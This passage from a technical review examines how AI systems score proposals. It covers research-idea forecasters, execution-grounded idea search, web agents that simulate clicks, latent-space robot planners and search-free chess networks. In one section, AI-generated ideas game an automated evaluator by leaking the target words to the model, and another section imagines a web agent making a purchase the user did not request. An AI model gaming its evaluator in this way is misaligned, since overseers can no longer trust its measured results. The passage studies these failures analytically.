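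The most accurate version named a winner without first writing out its reasoning. A version trained to reason first, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers, scored 48%. The system also did not simulate the experiment step by step, as some planners for web browsing and robots do with single actions, so it was close to a direct value scorer. It read the same kind of text as the human reviewers, but it was trained on thousands of measured results.

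Wen and colleagues also tested whether the system was responding to superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. They then used a language model to generate other features that might sway the system, such as greater complexity, and kept 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the winner had more of the feature and 69% on pairs where the loser did. These features, or something correlated with them, therefore had some influence, but the system could usually identify the winner without their help.

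The comparison with people was much smaller. Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, raised the human figure to 60%.

Finally, the researchers tested the system on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. The ideas came from the same earlier study that supplied *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, so the projects probably overlap with its 43. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but weak.

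Later work shows how much such forecasters depend on relevant examples. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small 8-billion-parameter model on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. It reached 77.1% on held-out pairs, against 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model fell to 45.7%, and none of the other versions reached 50%. The strict scoring makes these figures look worse than they are, but the drop is large. On the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, one version reached 67.5%, compared with 77% for that team's own fine-tuned system.

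### Forecasting the size of an effect

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict scores rather than just pick a winner. They started from working programs for eight old machine-learning competitions and had language models propose and carry out changes. Five models then read each program, its current score and the proposed change, including the new code, and predicted the new score. The study had usable results for 269 ideas.

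The best forecaster, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, achieved an R² of 0.49, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.70 between its forecasts and the actual changes. The weakest, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13, or a correlation of 0.36. Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of ideas, but all five models underestimated large effects.

Some forecasting errors were large. When asked for a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, GPT-6 Astra proposed a stronger penalty on large weights. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would worsen the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score improved by 1.00.

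The mix of ideas probably makes the forecasts look better than they would in ordinary use. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse, which widened the range of results and made them easier to sort. If a more realistic set of ideas had half as much variance in its results and the noise in the forecasts stayed the same, R² would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 / (0.245 + 0.51) = 0.32, and the correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.57.

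In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared forecasts with a more demanding baseline, which repeats the project's last score. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments after seeing earlier results from the same project. The baseline had an average error of 0.61, measured in units of the project's usual change from one experiment to the next. A perfect forecaster would still have an error of at least 0.21, because training the same model again gives a slightly different score. The best forecasting models closed about half of the gap between these two errors.

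Forecasts are less accurate in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that leading language models correctly predicted between 14% and 26% of experimental outcomes, compared with about 20% for human experts. The experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered impossible to predict, while the models' accuracy did not track their own judgments of predictability in a comparable way. An evaluator that could identify predictable outcomes as well as the experts did could forecast those and leave the others to experiment.

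### Running every idea

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores ideas by their measured outcomes. A language model writes an idea in ordinary English, and another model call turns it into a change to an existing program. The system then runs the modified program and returns the result as a number. It can do this for hundreds of ideas, many of them in parallel.

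They gave it two tasks: improving the training of a small model that solves mathematics problems, and shortening the time needed to train a small text model to a fixed standard.

| | Starting program | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Training time for the text model | 35.9 min | 19.7 min | 2.1 min |

The search was *evolutionary*, meaning that it built new ideas from earlier successes. The first round consisted of 50 or 80 new ideas. In later rounds, the model was prompted either to combine the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting program or to propose something different from a random sample of earlier ideas. The search produced the results in the table within ten rounds. The human figure for mathematics is the best result by a student in a Stanford course that set the same task. The human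 figure for training time comes from a public competition in which people had been improving on one another's programs.

The researchers also used the text-model task to compare this search with generating the same number of unrelated ideas and keeping the best. The search did clearly better from its second round on, so the results helped with writing new ideas as well as choosing among old ones. These results are a measured version of the outcome information that Drexler expected proposers to bring to a plan.

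Experimental scores can also be misleading. In early tests, some ideas scored well by exploiting the evaluator, changing the text model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, and the researchers had to close this loophole. The search also chose its best mathematics result by accuracy on the same problems used to report that accuracy, so 69.4% may be slightly too high.

The researchers then used the measured results as rewards to train Qwen3-30B, the model that writes the ideas, with reinforcement learning. Its average idea improved, but its best idea did not. The model had settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out, and it reasoned less.

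This makes sense because the training rewards each idea separately, whereas a researcher may need only one excellent idea. Suppose a simple idea always scores 50, while an ambitious idea scores 70 in 5% of cases, 45 in 45% of cases, and 0 in the remaining 50% because it crashes.

| Ideas the model writes | Average score | Chance that at least one of 100 ideas scores 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Half simple, half ambitious | 37 | 92% |
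| All simple | 50 | 0% |

Training that raises the average will move the model from the first row to the second. Every reward in this example is an accurate measurement, so a better evaluator would not prevent this shift. To prevent it, the training would have to reward variety or the best result in a batch.

### How much a correlated score gains

The evaluators differ mainly in how closely their scores track real results, and simple arithmetic shows what that is worth. Let X be an idea's text score and V its real value, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If X and V are jointly normal with correlation r, then

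V = r × X + √(1 − r²) × ε

where ε is the part of the value that the text score misses. It averages zero and is independent of X. Someone who picks the highest X out of n ideas has learned nothing about ε, so its average for the chosen idea is still zero. The average value of the chosen idea is therefore

average gain = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. The same assumptions give the chance that the higher-scoring of two random ideas is really the better one, which is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

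| Correlation r | Better of two ideas identified | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.32 | 40% | −0.49 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 55% | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 1.08 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 |

With a correlation of zero, the highest-scoring of 100 proposals is on average no better than one picked at random. With a negative correlation, reading more proposals leads to a worse choice, because the highest text score goes to a worse idea. With a positive correlation, improving the evaluator can help more than adding ideas. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the gain from ten ideas to 0.92, while going from ten ideas to 100 at r = 0.3 increases it only to 0.75.

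Bansal and colleagues use the same rule to estimate that Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea has, on average, about 70% of the advantage of the best idea available. Wen and colleagues found an accuracy of 63.6% on unpublished projects, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.41. That conversion is rough because they paired new ideas with existing methods instead of pairing ideas at random.

### What the reviewers' scores were worth

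For the 24 AI ideas, the reviewers' effectiveness scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the later results, which implies that choosing the highest-scored of ten proposals would gain 0.26 standard deviations. Individual effectiveness reviews of the finished AI projects had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so the gain is at most about half a point on the ten-point scale. For the human ideas, the correlation of 0.02 implies a gain of only 0.03 standard deviations. For excitement, the AI ideas' correlation of −0.32 implies that choosing the most exciting of ten proposals would produce a project about half a standard deviation less exciting than average.

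These estimates are very uncertain. With only 24 ideas, the 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, which gives an interval of −0.38 to 0.83 standard deviations for the gain from choosing among ten. The interval around −0.32 runs from −0.64 to 0.09, so even the negative result for excitement may be due to chance.

Noise in the later scores also lowers the measured correlation. Each finished project had only four or five reviews, and reviewers disagree. If half of the variation in the projects' scores came from this disagreement, the correlation between the proposal scores and the projects' true effectiveness would be 0.17 / √0.5 = 0.24.

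The assumption of normal distributions is most doubtful among the highest scores, the ones that matter for choosing. Reviewers might be good at recognising hopeless ideas but unable to rank the promising ones, in which case the overall correlation would be positive but reading another 90 proposals would hardly improve the choice. Or one idea in 200 might be worth more than all the others together but look ordinary on paper, and a correlation calculated from 43 projects could not show whether reviewers would find it.

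Proposal scores are a less reliable guide when AI and human ideas are mixed. Reviewers of the proposals rated the AI ideas 1.17 points higher than the human ideas on expected effectiveness, but reviewers of the finished projects rated them 0.66 points lower. Someone choosing the most promising proposal from both groups would therefore tend to pick from the group that did slightly worse, even if the scores were a fair guide within each group.

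### Reading first, testing later

A weak evaluator can still be useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas but can run only ten experiments, each of which measures one idea's value without error. Under the same normal assumptions, testing ten ideas at random and keeping the best gains 1.54 standard deviations. If the laboratory first shortlists ten ideas with a text score that correlates at 0.17 with real value, the gain rises to about 1.8. With a forecaster that correlates at 0.7, it rises to about 2.4, close to the 2.51 from testing all 100. Bansal and colleagues similarly conclude that forecasts can help researchers decide which experiments to run but cannot yet replace experiments.

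Choosing ideas by their text can therefore also select for effectiveness, to a degree that depends on the evaluator. For the reviewers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the best estimates range from almost no such selection to a small amount. Wen and colleagues' system did better with much the same kind of input because they trained it on measured results.

A correlation also describes only the ideas and conditions in the study. If a new generation of language models made elaborate prompting pointless, a forecaster trained on older papers might fail to adapt, like Kenton and colleagues' thermostat, until someone retrained it on newer results.

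## Web and robot planners that simulate each action before scoring it

An AI agent using a website makes a new choice every few seconds, whereas a forecaster of research results makes one prediction about a project that may take weeks. Some web agents predict the result of each possible click before choosing one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey such systems and describe a common pattern in which the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the immediate consequence of each, and a scoring rule selects the best.

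The survey covers *text world models*, which write their predictions as text. Some write out the whole next state, while others describe only the changes. Describing only the changes saves effort on the web, where a page's code may be very long and a click alters a small part of it. One system in the survey applies the same pattern to software, predicting the test report each candidate patch would get and using those predictions to pick a patch before running the slow real tests.

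### One click in WebDreamer

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a web agent that uses language models for all three steps. In one example, from a shopping site, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box.

1. A language model reads the user's request and a screenshot of the page, and suggests several actions. A second prompt removes the ones that seem irrelevant.
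2. For each remaining action, the world model describes how the page would change.
3. A scoring prompt presents the request, the current page and the predicted changes. The model answers that the task would be complete (1 point), on track (0.5) or neither (0). The program repeats the simulation and the scoring several times and averages the results.
4. The program carries out the action with the highest average, takes a new screenshot and returns to step 1.

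Clicking "Electronics" scored highest, at 0.8, which is the average of, for example, three answers of "complete" (1 each) and two of "on track" (0.5 each). The procedure is a rough version of the outcome formula, with a three-point scale for U.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a *reactive* agent and a *tree search* agent. The reactive agent carries out the model's suggested action without simulating anything. The tree search agent tries actions for real and goes back if they don't help.

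| Tasks completed | VisualWebArena (test sites) | Online-Mind2Web (real sites) | Mind2Web-Live (real sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | – | – |

Tree search has no scores on real websites because it needs a way to undo its actions. On the test sites, which the researchers hosted themselves, the agent could reset the site and replay its steps, but it can't reset a real shop after placing an order. Tree search was also slow, averaging 786 seconds per task on the test shop, compared with 179 for WebDreamer and 88 for the reactive agent.

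The gains on real websites were 11 tasks out of 100 and five out of 104, so chance may explain part of them, although all three comparisons favour simulation. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the table is more useful for comparing the methods than for judging what web agents can do now.

Better forecasts also led to better choices. When a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was the world model, WebDreamer completed 17.2% of the VisualWebArena tasks, about the same as the reactive agent. Gu and colleagues then trained that model on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, and the figure rose to 21.9%, with a similar gain on the real sites. Only the world model had changed, so the scores must have depended on the content of its forecasts.

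WebDreamer normally looks one step ahead. Looking two or three steps ahead on Online-Mind2Web reduced its success, though it still beat the reactive agent. To simulate a second step, a model must generate an action for a page that exists only as a description. The model tended to generate actions that would help with the task, such as clicking on the right product, even if the predicted page had no such link. Every first action then seemed to lead to success, so the scorer had little basis for choosing between them.

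Even one-step errors add up over a task. Gu and colleagues collected 141 page states, each with a known correct action and some incorrect ones. With the trained world model, the correct action scored at least as high as all the others in 83% of states, but it did so at every step in only 52% of tasks.

### Newer agents and what choosing adds

*Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar agent in two text-based simulations, one of household chores (134 tasks) and one of simple science experiments (90 tasks). The agent proposes up to eight actions and predicts one step ahead. It also stores lessons from earlier attempts and adds the relevant ones to its prompts.

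| Tasks completed on a single attempt | Chores: reactive | Chores: simulating | Science: reactive | Science: simulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 20.1% | 65.7% | 31.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.9% | 28.4% | 34.4% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 56.7% |

The agent did better than the reactive agent in five of the six comparisons, but with Gemma it took 6.7 seconds per step instead of 0.5. The stored lessons account for only part of the gain, since the Gemma version without them still completed 56.7% of the chores. Simulation does not always help, however, since WorldEvolver, an earlier agent with a learning world model, did worse on the chores than the reactive agent with two of the three language models.

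Choosing among scored actions explains little of the gain. When Lu and colleagues limited the Gemma agent to one candidate action per step, it had nothing to rank but still completed 60.4% of the chores. A final prompt still included the forecast and allowed the model to write a different action. With 16 candidates, the agent completed 64.2%, slightly less than with eight.

The scores did matter when there were several candidates. The evaluator gives each action k a cost C_k from 0 to 100, and the program turns the costs into weights:

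weight of action k = exp(−C_k / λ) / Σ_j exp(−C_j / λ)

The final prompt lists the weights, and the agent took an action with the highest weight in about 80% of its decisions. At the usual setting of λ = 10, an action with a cost of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cost of 40. At λ = 50, the lower-cost action gets less than twice the weight. Success on the chores fell to 53.7% at that setting, so eight candidates with nearly equal weights did worse than a single candidate. The same change made almost no difference on the science tasks.

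### When the predicted outcome is a text

The evaluator in these agents never sees the predicted web page or room. It reads a description of it. Lu and colleagues' scoring prompt lists each action with its predicted observation directly below, and it also includes the goal, the history, the current observation and some stored lessons. It asks for a low cost if an action is likely to make progress or reveal something useful. It warns that the forecasts are "uncertain suggestions, not facts". The cost is therefore a function of five main texts:

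C = f(goal, history, current observation, action, predicted observation)

An action could get a good score because its forecast describes real progress, because the action itself sounds sensible, or because the forecast is confidently worded. In the last case, the evaluator has the same weakness as an evaluator that scores plan descriptions, though it scores the description of a result.

A forecast can also be mostly accurate but useless for choosing an action. Li and colleagues describe research on a simulated shop in which a predicted page could closely match the real one in wording and meaning but omit the product the agent was looking for, which would lead the agent to the wrong choice. A less similar page that included the product could lead it to the right one.

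The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) plays small grid games such as Minesweeper without being told the rules. It predicts both the next state and the reward in plain language, takes the action with the most favourable prediction and periodically rewrites its own list of rules after playing. It reached a 54% success rate at Minesweeper, against 26% for an untrained agent that had the true rules. Its language model was also trained on the results of its games, so the written rules were not the only reason for its success.

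### Taking the prediction away

Gu and colleagues tested how much the forecast contributes when an evaluator reads both the action and the forecast. On the shopping tasks in VisualWebArena, they skipped the simulation and had the same model score each proposed action directly. This version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system, WebDreamer. In their main results, the reactive agent completed 19.3% of the shopping tasks and WebDreamer completed 26.3%, so most of the gain of about seven percentage points depended on simulation.

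This is good evidence that writing down a forecast helps, but it does not show that the version without one scored actions without predicting their consequences. A language model that rates "click Electronics" may predict what the Electronics page contains without writing it down, like the reader in the clinic example who imagines a plan's results and reports only a score. Chess offers a cleaner test because researchers can train a network to score moves without any written prediction.

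Lu and colleagues did not remove the forecasts from their agent, so their results cannot separate the value of predicting from the value of the additional prompts.

### Same action, different facts

To apply the check for outcome-directedness to a web agent, suppose a user only wants to know the total price of an order, and the shop changes its checkout so that the "Continue" button places the order immediately instead of opening a review page. Clicking "Continue" used to be a good action, but it is now a bad one because it makes a purchase the user didn't ask for.

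If the page displays a notice about the change, WebDreamer's world model can use the notice in the screenshot to predict an unwanted order, which should lower the action's score. If the page looks the same as before, the model will still predict a review page, and the error will become apparent only after the agent has bought something. WebDreamer doesn't save information from one task for use in the next, so it would make the same mistake again.

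Lu and colleagues' agent could adapt after one bad purchase. It records what followed each action, and before each forecast it retrieves up to five records of similar actions and up to eight general rules. The next forecast for "click Continue" could therefore mention the order. Adding this memory to the world model alone raised success on the chores from 56.7% to 68.7% but lowered success on the science tasks from 38.9% to 36.7%.

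One of their examples comes close to the check. In a science task, the agent had to focus on an object before picking it up. The evaluator assigned picking up the object a cost of 40 before the agent had focused on it and 10 afterwards, so the same action got a different score when its likely consequence changed. But the evaluator also read the history, which showed that the agent had focused on the object, so the cost might have fallen even if the forecast was poor. A stricter test would give the new fact to the world model but not to the evaluator.

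### Running the plans that a planner rejected

A task's success rate depends on the evaluator's choices, the quality of the proposals, and any later corrections. Zhang and Li (2026) separated these influences in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* by executing the action sequences a planner had considered, including those it rejected. They studied two published models, JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which plan movements from images.

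These models predict lists of numbers instead of texts. An encoder converts the current image into such a list, called a *latent* representation, and the world model predicts how a sequence of actions c would change it. A second list comes from an image of the goal. The score is essentially the squared distance between the two lists:

score(c) = ‖ predicted representation after c − representation of the goal ‖²

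The planner draws random action sequences, keeps the ones with the lowest scores (lower is better), draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for several rounds. It then executes the average of the best sequences from the last round.

Zhang and Li used four simulated tasks. The planner moves a ball through a U-shaped maze in PointMaze, gets from one room to another through a door in Wall, pushes a T-shaped block into position in Push-T, and moves a robot arm's gripper to a point beyond a wall in MetaWorld. For each task, they ran 144 episodes and took 64 action sequences from the planner's first round of search and 64 from its last. They ran every sequence from the same starting state and divided its final distance from the goal by the distance that counts as success, so a result below 1 is a success. The method requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state,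 which rules out real robots.

They summarise the score's accuracy as *normalised regret*:

normalised regret = (result of the top-scored sequence − best result) / (average result − best result)

Each published figure is the sum of this fraction's numerators over all episodes, divided by the sum of its denominators. A value of 0 means always choosing the best sequence, and 1 is what random choice would give. Suppose four sequences end at distances of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 4 from the goal, and the one that ends at 1.5 has the best score. The average distance is 2, so the normalised regret is (1.5 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.67. The choice is better than average, but it misses the goal, although another sequence would have reached it.

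The results for JEPA-WM with a small search were:

| | Normalised regret, first round | Normalised regret, last round | Some last-round sequence succeeds | Top-scored one succeeds | Random one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.39 | 0.61 | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| Push-T | 0.31 | 0.58 | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Wall | 0.37 | 0.38 | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
| MetaWorld | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

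On the first three tasks, the score was clearly better than chance. But in the last round on PointMaze, 130 episodes had at least one successful sequence, and the top-scored sequence succeeded in only 81 of them. Regret was also higher in the last round than in the first, though barely on Wall. Earlier rounds had removed the sequences that were easy to identify as bad from their scores, and the score was a poor measure of the differences between those that remained.

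To find out whether the error came from the forecast or the distance measure, Zhang and Li applied the same measure to the image that each sequence actually produced. In PointMaze, normalised regret in the last round fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so almost all the error came from the forecasts. In Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53, so even a perfect forecast would have helped little, because a small distance between representations did not reliably mean that the block was in the right place. In the notation used for Turner's diamond planner, the fault was in M (the forecast) for PointMaze and in U (the distance measure) for Push-T.

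### More search, and a second look

Zhang and Li then varied two other parts of the planner. A small search scored 320 sequences per plan, and a large one scored 9,000. The planner either carried out one plan to the end or *replanned*, meaning it executed the first sixth of its plan, took a new image and planned again.

| Successful episodes, JEPA-WM | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
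|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

The larger search used the same score and still raised the success rate of a single plan on every task, by improving the whole group of final sequences. After a large search in PointMaze, the top-scored sequence succeeded in 75.7% of episodes and a randomly chosen one from the last round in 76.9%. Using the score over 30 rounds had led the search to a good region, but choosing the top-scored sequence within that region was no better than choosing one at random.

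With the large search, replanning raised the success rate on PointMaze from 77.1% to 91.0%. Replanning with small searches also beat a single plan chosen from 9,000 sequences, even though it scored at most 1,920 per episode. On Push-T, however, Zhang and Li found that a single plan chosen from the same total of 1,920 sequences succeeded in 48.6% of episodes, against 36.1% for replanning.

The sources of error may explain when replanning helps. A new image corrects a wrong forecast of the ball's position, but it doesn't correct a distance measure that misjudges where the block should go. Wall fits this explanation, since its errors came partly from the forecasts and replanning helped, but three tasks are too few to establish the pattern.

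*MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) compared reactive and simulating language-model agents on 24 tasks that required several online tools. The reactive agent called a tool, read the real answer and continued. The simulating agents planned a whole sequence of calls using answers predicted by a world model, then executed the sequence without revising it. Five of the six simulating versions got a higher overall score than the reactive agent, largely because they chose better tools and filled in their inputs more accurately. But all six scored lower on fulfilling the user's request, at 31.4% to 38.5% compared with the reactive agent's 46.8%. The reactive agent made more failed calls, but it could detect the failures and try something else.

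A system that observes the results of its actions can therefore adjust to them, much like the monitoring in Drexler's open agency. If someone tilted the maze, the next image would show the ball's unexpected position, and the planner would continue from there even if its world model did not account for the tilt. A reactive web agent has no outcome evaluator, but it can also respond when a click leads to the wrong page. To avoid an irreversible action, however, a system has to predict the result before acting.

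A high success rate is weak evidence of a good evaluator. With replanning, the planner succeeded on PointMaze about 90% of the time at both search sizes. Yet the score missed more than a third of the available successes in the small search, and the final choice based on it was no better than chance in the large one.

A better ranking does not guarantee more success either. Zhang and Li trained a new scorer for PointMaze that roughly halved the regret on a fixed set of sequences. Successful episodes fell from 33 out of 48 to 28 when it chose among the planner's final sequences, and to 21 when it directed the whole search. In most episodes where only the original method succeeded, the new scorer's plan had ended closer to the goal when the ball's velocity was also counted, but the test of success ignored velocity.

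### Whether search found the evaluators' faults

Scoring 28 times as many sequences raised the success rate of JEPA-WM's single plans by between 15 and 55 percentage points on the three tasks where Zhang and Li tried it. Turner had worried that a wide search would find plans that the evaluator overrates, but Turner's examples involve a rare plan with an enormous false score. The evaluator's errors in these tasks seem instead to have made similar sequences harder to tell apart. Executing the average of the ten best sequences may also have helped, because one overrated sequence has limited influence on an average.

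The comparison between small and large searches left out MetaWorld, the task with the least reliable score. The evaluator's errors on this task were also more systematic. When Zhang and Li had it score action sequences from existing recordings, its top choice was worse than a random one, with a normalised regret of 1.99. In 26% of episodes at least one recorded sequence reached the goal, but the top-scored sequence never did. In a separate test with scripted movements, the top-scored candidate kept the gripper still or moved it at random in 745 of 750 cases. A wider search guided by this score might therefore only find higher-scoring plans that still accomplish nothing.

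The new PointMaze scorer also suggests this, because success fell further when the planner relied more on the scorer. But none of these searches resembles the one Turner described. They covered either 9,000 randomly drawn 30-step sequences or at most 16 suggestions from a language model, and no proposer had studied the evaluator to learn what it scores too highly.

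## Chess without search: scores that reflect outcomes without predicting them

Web and robot planners forecast the result of each action before scoring it, but a chess program can skip the forecast. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to score chess moves directly, and it reached grandmaster level against human opponents on the website Lichess. This result tests the claim that a propose-and-select system is outcome-directed *only* if its evaluator scores predicted consequences, because the network picks moves that tend to win without computing how the opponent might reply.

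### Learning from an engine that searches

The network learned from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Stockfish tries out sequences of moves and replies on an internal board, estimates the value of the positions where it stops, and works back from those estimates to a score for each move it could make now. It is an outcome evaluator with an exact world model, the rules of chess.

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores. The researchers converted each score to a percentage chance of winning:

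win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

Here c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn, so a one-pawn lead counts as 59% and a five-pawn lead as 86%. Finally, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict this percentage from a line of text giving the position and the move. The largest version had 270 million parameters.

To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30, and plays the one with the highest score. The network is a direct value scorer because the program computes no future position.

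| | Looks ahead while playing | Rating in a tournament of programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training scores | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should take about 76% of the game points. Stockfish, the network's teacher, is rated 412 points higher than the network, so it should take about 91%. On Lichess the network reached 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical blunders more severely. Memorization cannot explain its success with the puzzles, since only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data.

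The network's only input is the current position, and every forced win gets the same top score, so it could switch between winning plans without completing any. In one game, a smaller version chose a checkmate in five moves over one in three. For games on Lichess, the researchers therefore used Stockfish, which does search, when the five best moves all scored above 99%. If Stockfish also rated those moves as winning, the program played Stockfish's choice among them.

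### Scoring the move, the position or the resemblance

Ruoss and colleagues compared three evaluators, all trained on Stockfish's judgments:

- The *action-value* network scores the move directly, as described above.
- The *state-value* network scores positions. The program makes each legal move on a copy of the board and picks the one that leaves the opponent with the lowest score.
- The *behavioural cloning* network estimates how likely Stockfish would be to choose each move, and the program plays the likeliest.

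The state-value version is closest to an outcome evaluator because it scores the correctly predicted result of a move, though it looks only one move ahead. Behavioural cloning is closest to a description evaluator because its score measures resemblance to an expert's choices, and its training examples contain no information about how good the chosen move or the alternatives were.

The researchers ran the comparison with small networks of 9 million parameters. The last two columns give ratings relative to behavioural cloning.

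| | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State-value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Behavioural cloning | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

In the first three columns, the network that scores moves directly does better, but it had about 30 times as many training examples because each position offers about 30 moves. When every network learned from 40 million examples, the difference between action-value and state-value shrank to 12 points, within the margin of error. Computing the next position therefore brought no measurable advantage. A chess move changes the board in a simple way that a network can presumably learn to take into account. The result of a click on an unfamiliar website is harder to infer, which may be why written forecasts helped WebDreamer.

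Behavioural cloning stayed about 250 Elo points behind, a gap at which the stronger player wins roughly 80% of the points in a match. Ruoss and colleagues suspect this is because its examples record only which move was best. If the same holds for plans, an evaluator would learn less from a collection of successful plans than from records that also include how badly the other plans did.

### Looking ahead inside the network

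Even when a chess program computes no future positions, its network may internally do something similar to looking ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with search. They switched off the search and studied the part of the network that proposes moves. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), that part is trained to match how often a search visited each move, while a separate output is trained on who won the game.

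In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on the square g6, a black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. To test this, the researchers ran the network on the original board and on a slightly altered one where a different move was best. They then copied the internal activity for one square at a time from the altered run into the original run.

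Across 22,500 puzzles, disturbing the square of the player's *next* move in this way lowered the log odds of the correct first move by as much as 1.88 on average in one layer, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. A simple classifier could also read the player's next move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

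This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. They also followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search would. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* argues against learned search, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that disturbing the squares involved in one winning line often made Leela switch to another. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though traces of the seventh were faint and the results varied greatly with the type of position.

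Look-ahead does not always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer and the final output was wrong. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

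When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training examples, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of these positions, so the training was not at fault. The network's other output, which predicts who will win, also rated the position after the correct move above the position after the chosen move in 97% of cases. The network had probably learned to favour safe moves because they are usually good, and did so here even though they were not.

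None of these teams examined Ruoss and colleagues' network. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may also look ahead, because it resembles Leela's in design and strength. "Predicts no result" therefore describes the program around the network, and whether the network itself looks ahead remains an open question.

### Changed positions and changed rules

We can apply the causal test of agency by adding a black bishop that guards the square where a white queen was about to land safely. The text of the move stays the same, but the move now loses the queen. The network takes the position as input along with the move, so the move's score should fall immediately. The network could hardly solve 95% of the puzzles if its scores did not respond to such details.

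So the word "only" is too strong if predicting consequences means computing them as a separate step, because a system whose evaluator gives only a score can still respond to changed consequences within a single decision. If hidden look-ahead also counts as prediction, the claim might hold, but an engineer couldn't apply it by reading a system's design and would have to examine the network's internals, as Jenner and colleagues did.

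A changed rule is different, because the rules were the same in every training example and are not part of the input. In chess today, a player who has no legal move but is not in check gets a draw by stalemate. Suppose a new rule makes stalemate a loss for that player. A player who is losing badly can sacrifice a last piece to force stalemate or play on with a 10% chance of winning.

| Score for stalemate / playing on | Old rule | New rule | New rule, after retraining |
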